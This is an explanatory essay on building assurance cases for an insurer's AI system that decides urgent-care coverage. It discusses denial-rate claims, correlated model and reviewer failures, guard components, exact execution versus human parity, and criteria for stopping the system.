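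In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the finished case records the defeaters and the responses to them. The insurer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Until it does, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

### A case for the injection rule

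Suppose the insurer wants to claim that the rate of wrongful denials that delay urgent care is below 2 in 1,000. The rate has to be measured over urgent requests, meaning requests for patients with a condition on the emergency list. If it were measured over all requests, and 1% of those were urgent, a limit of 2 in 1,000 would allow the insurer to wrongly refuse one urgent patient in five. The insurer should also count an urgent request as denied if it remains unanswered after one working day. Otherwise, the system could meet the limit by leaving difficult cases undetermined for weeks.

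The table breaks this claim into four smaller ones.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The stored rule never refuses a patient with an emergency condition | An expert's comparison with the policy, and a proof for every combination of facts | The stored emergency list is complete and current |
| Facts | The system almost always finds the emergency condition | Blind readings of urgent files | The doctor mentioned the condition in the file |
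| Application | With the right rule and facts, the verdict is almost always right | Test cases run on the version now in use | Real files are no harder than the test files |
| Review | Clinicians catch most wrongful denials before the letter goes out | Files with planted errors in the normal queue | Clinicians don't overlook the same things as the model |

A solver can supply the proof for the rules. The insurer states the safety property separately from the formula: if D is true, the patient is covered. The solver then searches for a combination of facts that violates this property. For the formula with the misplaced bracket, it would immediately return the case of an emergency patient whose assessment is over a year old.

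*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) applies this method to published clinical guidelines. One of them forbids sending home a baby with a fever who has any of several high-risk markers. The solver proved that a faithful encoding met this safety property for all 1,696 combinations of age and markers. When the researchers left one blood marker out of the encoding, the solver found a case in which a 22-day-old baby would be sent home despite a dangerous result. If the researchers had also left that marker out of the safety property, the faulty encoding would have passed.

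The claim about facts is harder to support, because a blind reader can't find a condition that the doctor never wrote down. The insurer can partly check this assumption by searching hospital claims for patients who needed emergency treatment soon after being refused. This search misses patients who stayed at home or paid for treatment themselves.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if all the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The four claims in the table don't meet this standard. Even if every verdict were correct, a backlog of unsent letters like the one in the WISeR pilot could keep an urgent patient waiting. The insurer therefore needs a fifth claim, that decisions reach doctors on time, with delivery records as evidence.

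### Why layers of protection cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose tests show that the model wrongly denies 10 of every 1,000 urgent requests (1%), 8 because it misreads the file and 2 because it misapplies the rule. Reviewers catch 90% of planted errors. Multiplying the 1% by the 10% that reviewers miss gives 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit.

The calculation is valid only if reviewers also catch 90% of the model's real errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot. If reviewers follow the model's reasoning and catch only 40% of its errors, 6 in 1,000 urgent patients receive a wrongful denial, which is three times the limit.

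Having reviewers read the file before they see the verdict removes the model's influence on them. But the model and the reviewers may still fail on the same files, because some files are hard for both. The invented figures below assume that 10% of urgent files are hard.

| | Clear files (90%) | Difficult files (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrongly denies | 0.2% | 8.2% | 1% |
| Reviewer would miss the error | 5% | 55% | 10% |
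| Both fail | 0.01% | 4.51% | 0.46% |

The averages for the model and the reviewer are the same as before, but the two now fail together on 4.6 in 1,000 urgent requests instead of 1. In general,

rate of joint failure = (average model error × average reviewer miss rate) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from file to file. Here it adds 3.6 in 1,000. It would be negative if reviewers were at their best on the files that the model handles worst, so an insurer should train its reviewers on the model's typical errors.

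Bloomfield and Rushby have no doubt that a second, differently built check makes a system more reliable, but they consider it very difficult to establish by how much. They warn that "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent". It is therefore risky for an assurance case to multiply the two checks' failure probabilities, even if the extra check does make the system safer.

The insurer can instead measure how many of the model's own errors reviewers catch, but a small test isn't enough. Reviewers who catch 18 of 20 errors could still be missing 28% in the long run, which would mean 2.8 wrongful denials per 1,000 urgent requests. Or the insurer can test the whole process, which takes 1,497 urgent requests without a wrongful denial, or about 150,000 requests of all kinds. If it has no evidence about how reviewers handle the model's errors, it should claim only the model's own rate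 of 1%.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, propose a general structure for AI safety cases called the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects technical measurements to the harm they are meant to help prevent. A grounded case uses established methods such as hazard analysis.

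The top level of the structure is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Faster approvals would help most of the insurer's patients and save the company money. The risk of a wrongful denial would fall mainly on patients with unusual files, some of whom need emergency care. The insurer would have to justify this distribution with more than a low average error rate.

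The next level down is an argument about the whole system, including the staff and the setting. It has to show that the system is safe both in the conditions it was designed for and outside them, for instance when a hospital sends handwritten notes. The lowest level covers the model itself. If the institution uses a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, it needs claims about both that model and the model's performance on the particular task.

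Habli and colleagues handle unpredictable behaviour by tracing each hazard to something measurable. One example is a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The developers changed the training to penalise large changes, and the rate fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the safety case would need a further argument that it is acceptable.

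An insurer that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way. It can change the prompt, divide the task into smaller steps or restrict what the model may decide. Habli and colleagues also describe software that monitors an AI component and switches to a simpler alternative when performance drops. But they note that performance is often hard to assess during use, because the right answer isn't available for comparison. Silent misapplication poses this problem, so the insurer can't rely on such a monitor to detect a missed exception.

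The insurer also can't expect much help from the model's supplier. Habli and colleagues point out that published work on safety cases for general-purpose models focuses almost entirely on large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons. A supplier's safety case may cover those dangers very well but not address insurance exceptions at all. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to institutions that build closed-source models into safety-critical systems.

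### Guarding the model

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International would put less trust in the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they argue that engineers should focus on the "safe use of AI" instead of trying to establish "safe AI".

Bloomfield and Rushby start with the hazards and the system's surroundings, as aircraft engineers do. They say that software has caused crashes of modern aircraft because its safety requirements were inadequate, never because it failed to meet them. In the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, for example, the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor. Robodebt's error was also in the specification.

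Engineers can largely show that ordinary software is correct because they understand how it works. Nobody understands a language model in that much detail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) provide "very low confidence". In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they propose surrounding the model with simpler components that people can check thoroughly.

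One such component is a *guard*, a program that checks the output before it takes effect. Nuclear plants use the same principle. Their protection systems monitor a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and keep them within safe limits without modeling everything that happens in the core.

A guard for the injection rule could be a few lines of ordinary code. It would hold back any denial unless the stored answers rule out all three routes to coverage. It would also send any request with a diagnosis code from the emergency list straight to a clinician, whatever the model concluded. Engineers could test this code completely, and it would work the same way after any change to the model.

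The guard can only use the information it receives. If the doctor described an emergency in a letter but entered the code for ordinary back pain, the guard would let the denial through. Another language model that reads the letter might catch this, but it may also miss what the first one missed. The insurer would do better to put a required question about emergency symptoms on the request form, so that the answer comes from the doctor.

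The two approaches are compatible, since Habli and colleagues also recommend monitoring and backup components, and they differ mainly in emphasis. A case built on the BIG argument can give considerable weight to the model's measured performance if the risk is modest. Bloomfield and Rushby would want as much of the case as possible to rest on the guard.

### Exact execution or human parity

People who agree that a system needs an assurance case can still disagree about what evidence is enough. Under a strict standard of *exact execution*, a model should never give the final verdict where a program can apply the rule exactly. Under *human parity*, a model may give the verdict if it performs at least as well as people on the same cases and somebody reviews its work.

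Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that proofs are generally stronger than statistics supports exact execution. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is possible but very unlikely.

Human parity has practical appeal because the current process also makes mistakes and patients need decisions now. Habli and colleagues give a similar requirement in an example about detecting wildfires by satellite, where the new system may not raise false alarms more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

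Matching average human performance may still be too low a standard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. They also warn that small risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. A model that misreads an exception in a guideline may repeat that error across many cases.

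*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* provides evidence for both standards. The researchers built 832 clinical rule sets, 612 of which could violate a stated safety property. A solver and GPT-5.5 each found all 612 with no false alarms. The solver took about 3 milliseconds per rule set, and GPT-5.5 took about 6 seconds. On a subset with 20 violations, a panel of three physicians found 16 by majority vote.

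GPT-5.5 therefore did better than the physicians, which is more than human parity requires. But even with a perfect score, it could be missing up to 0.6% of violations, whereas the solver checks every possible input. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave 17 wrong answers. The solver's software also had a bug, which the researchers found and fixed during the study, that reported a rule set as safe when the solver had run out of time. The test used rules already in formal notation, so it provides little evidence of how well a model reads policies and patient files.

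Rules that need judgement are a problem for both standards. A program can't execute a requirement like "good character" exactly, so a person still has to make that judgement. Human parity is easier to apply, but if officials often disagree, the institution has to decide which of them the model should match. A model that agrees with the majority may also repeat the majority's prejudice.

Rare cases are a reason to have a program apply the rule exactly. An insurer may wait years for enough emergency patients with old assessments to measure how the model treats them, and it probably doesn't know how its human reviewers treat them either. A program can check all 16 combinations of the injection rule in an instant. This covers only the rule, so the insurer still has to measure how often the system recognises an emergency in a real file.

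Exact execution also makes unannounced model changes easier to handle, because these changes can't alter the formula. Under human parity, the insurer has to rely on rerunning its tests, and a fixed set of test cases detects only changes that affect similar cases. If a model extracts the facts for the engine, the insurer has to retest that step under either standard.

Executing the injection rule exactly takes little effort and is worth doing, but it removes only a small part of the risk. In the example above, an engine would eliminate the 2 errors in 1,000 that come from misapplying the rule, but not the 8 that come from misread files. If reviewers catch 40% of the remaining errors, 4.8 in 1,000 urgent patients are still wrongly denied, more than twice the limit. The insurer would gain more from improving how it collects facts about emergencies.

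### When to stop

An assurance case should state in advance what would make the institution stop using the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that if a case turns out to be unsupported, the operator may have to modify the system or take it offline. This is easier if people agreed on the conditions before anyone had a reason to explain the problem away.

The insurer could stop automatic processing of injection requests if any of the following happens:

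- An emergency patient receives a wrongful denial because of an error in the stored rule.
- The number of wrongful denials among urgent patients is too high to be compatible with the limit.
- Reviewers catch fewer planted errors than the case assumes, or have too many files to read them properly.
- The supplier changes or withdraws the model, or a previously stable test verdict changes.
- The policy changes and experts have not yet approved the new rules.
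- Somebody raises a serious doubt about the case and nobody resolves it by an agreed date.

One error in the stored rule is enough to refute the claim, because the system will repeat it for every similar patient. The claim allows for a few misread files, so a single one doesn't refute it. If the insurer receives 500 urgent requests a year and wrongly denies them at a rate of exactly 2 in 1,000, it would expect one wrongful denial a year and would see four or more in only about 2% of years. Four in one year would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. The insurer should still investigate the first wrongful denial immediately, because it would be indefensible to wait for three more emergency patients to suffer.

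Switching off the whole system will also make urgent patients wait longer if the insurer doesn't have enough staff to take over. The insurer can instead stop in stages, first holding back all denials while the system continues to approve patients whose records clearly show six weeks of physiotherapy. This is only safe if the fault doesn't affect approvals. Before launch, the insurer should rehearse the switch to manual work and count the staff it needs, so that it can stop the system if it has to.

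### Assurance cases as paperwork

Critics say safety cases easily become documents written to get approval. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite the review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. They also accept that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries adopt them mainly because the approach seems sensible.

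The format can make the problem worse, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

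Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired. They accept that a case written just before launch can become "paper safety", and criticise much of the work on advanced AI models for concentrating on that moment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

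This is a good description of how to write a safety case, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that safety cases prevent harm. An institution can at least make its case harder to fake. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. The insurer could give this job to a clinician who doesn't report to the project's manager, and let her choose which files to examine.

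It also matters whether an assurance case can still affect the decision to launch. CMS went ahead with the WISeR pilot despite Innovaccer's warning that its software wasn't ready. A thorough assurance case would have recorded the same doubts, but it would have helped patients only if someone had the power to delay the launch because of them.
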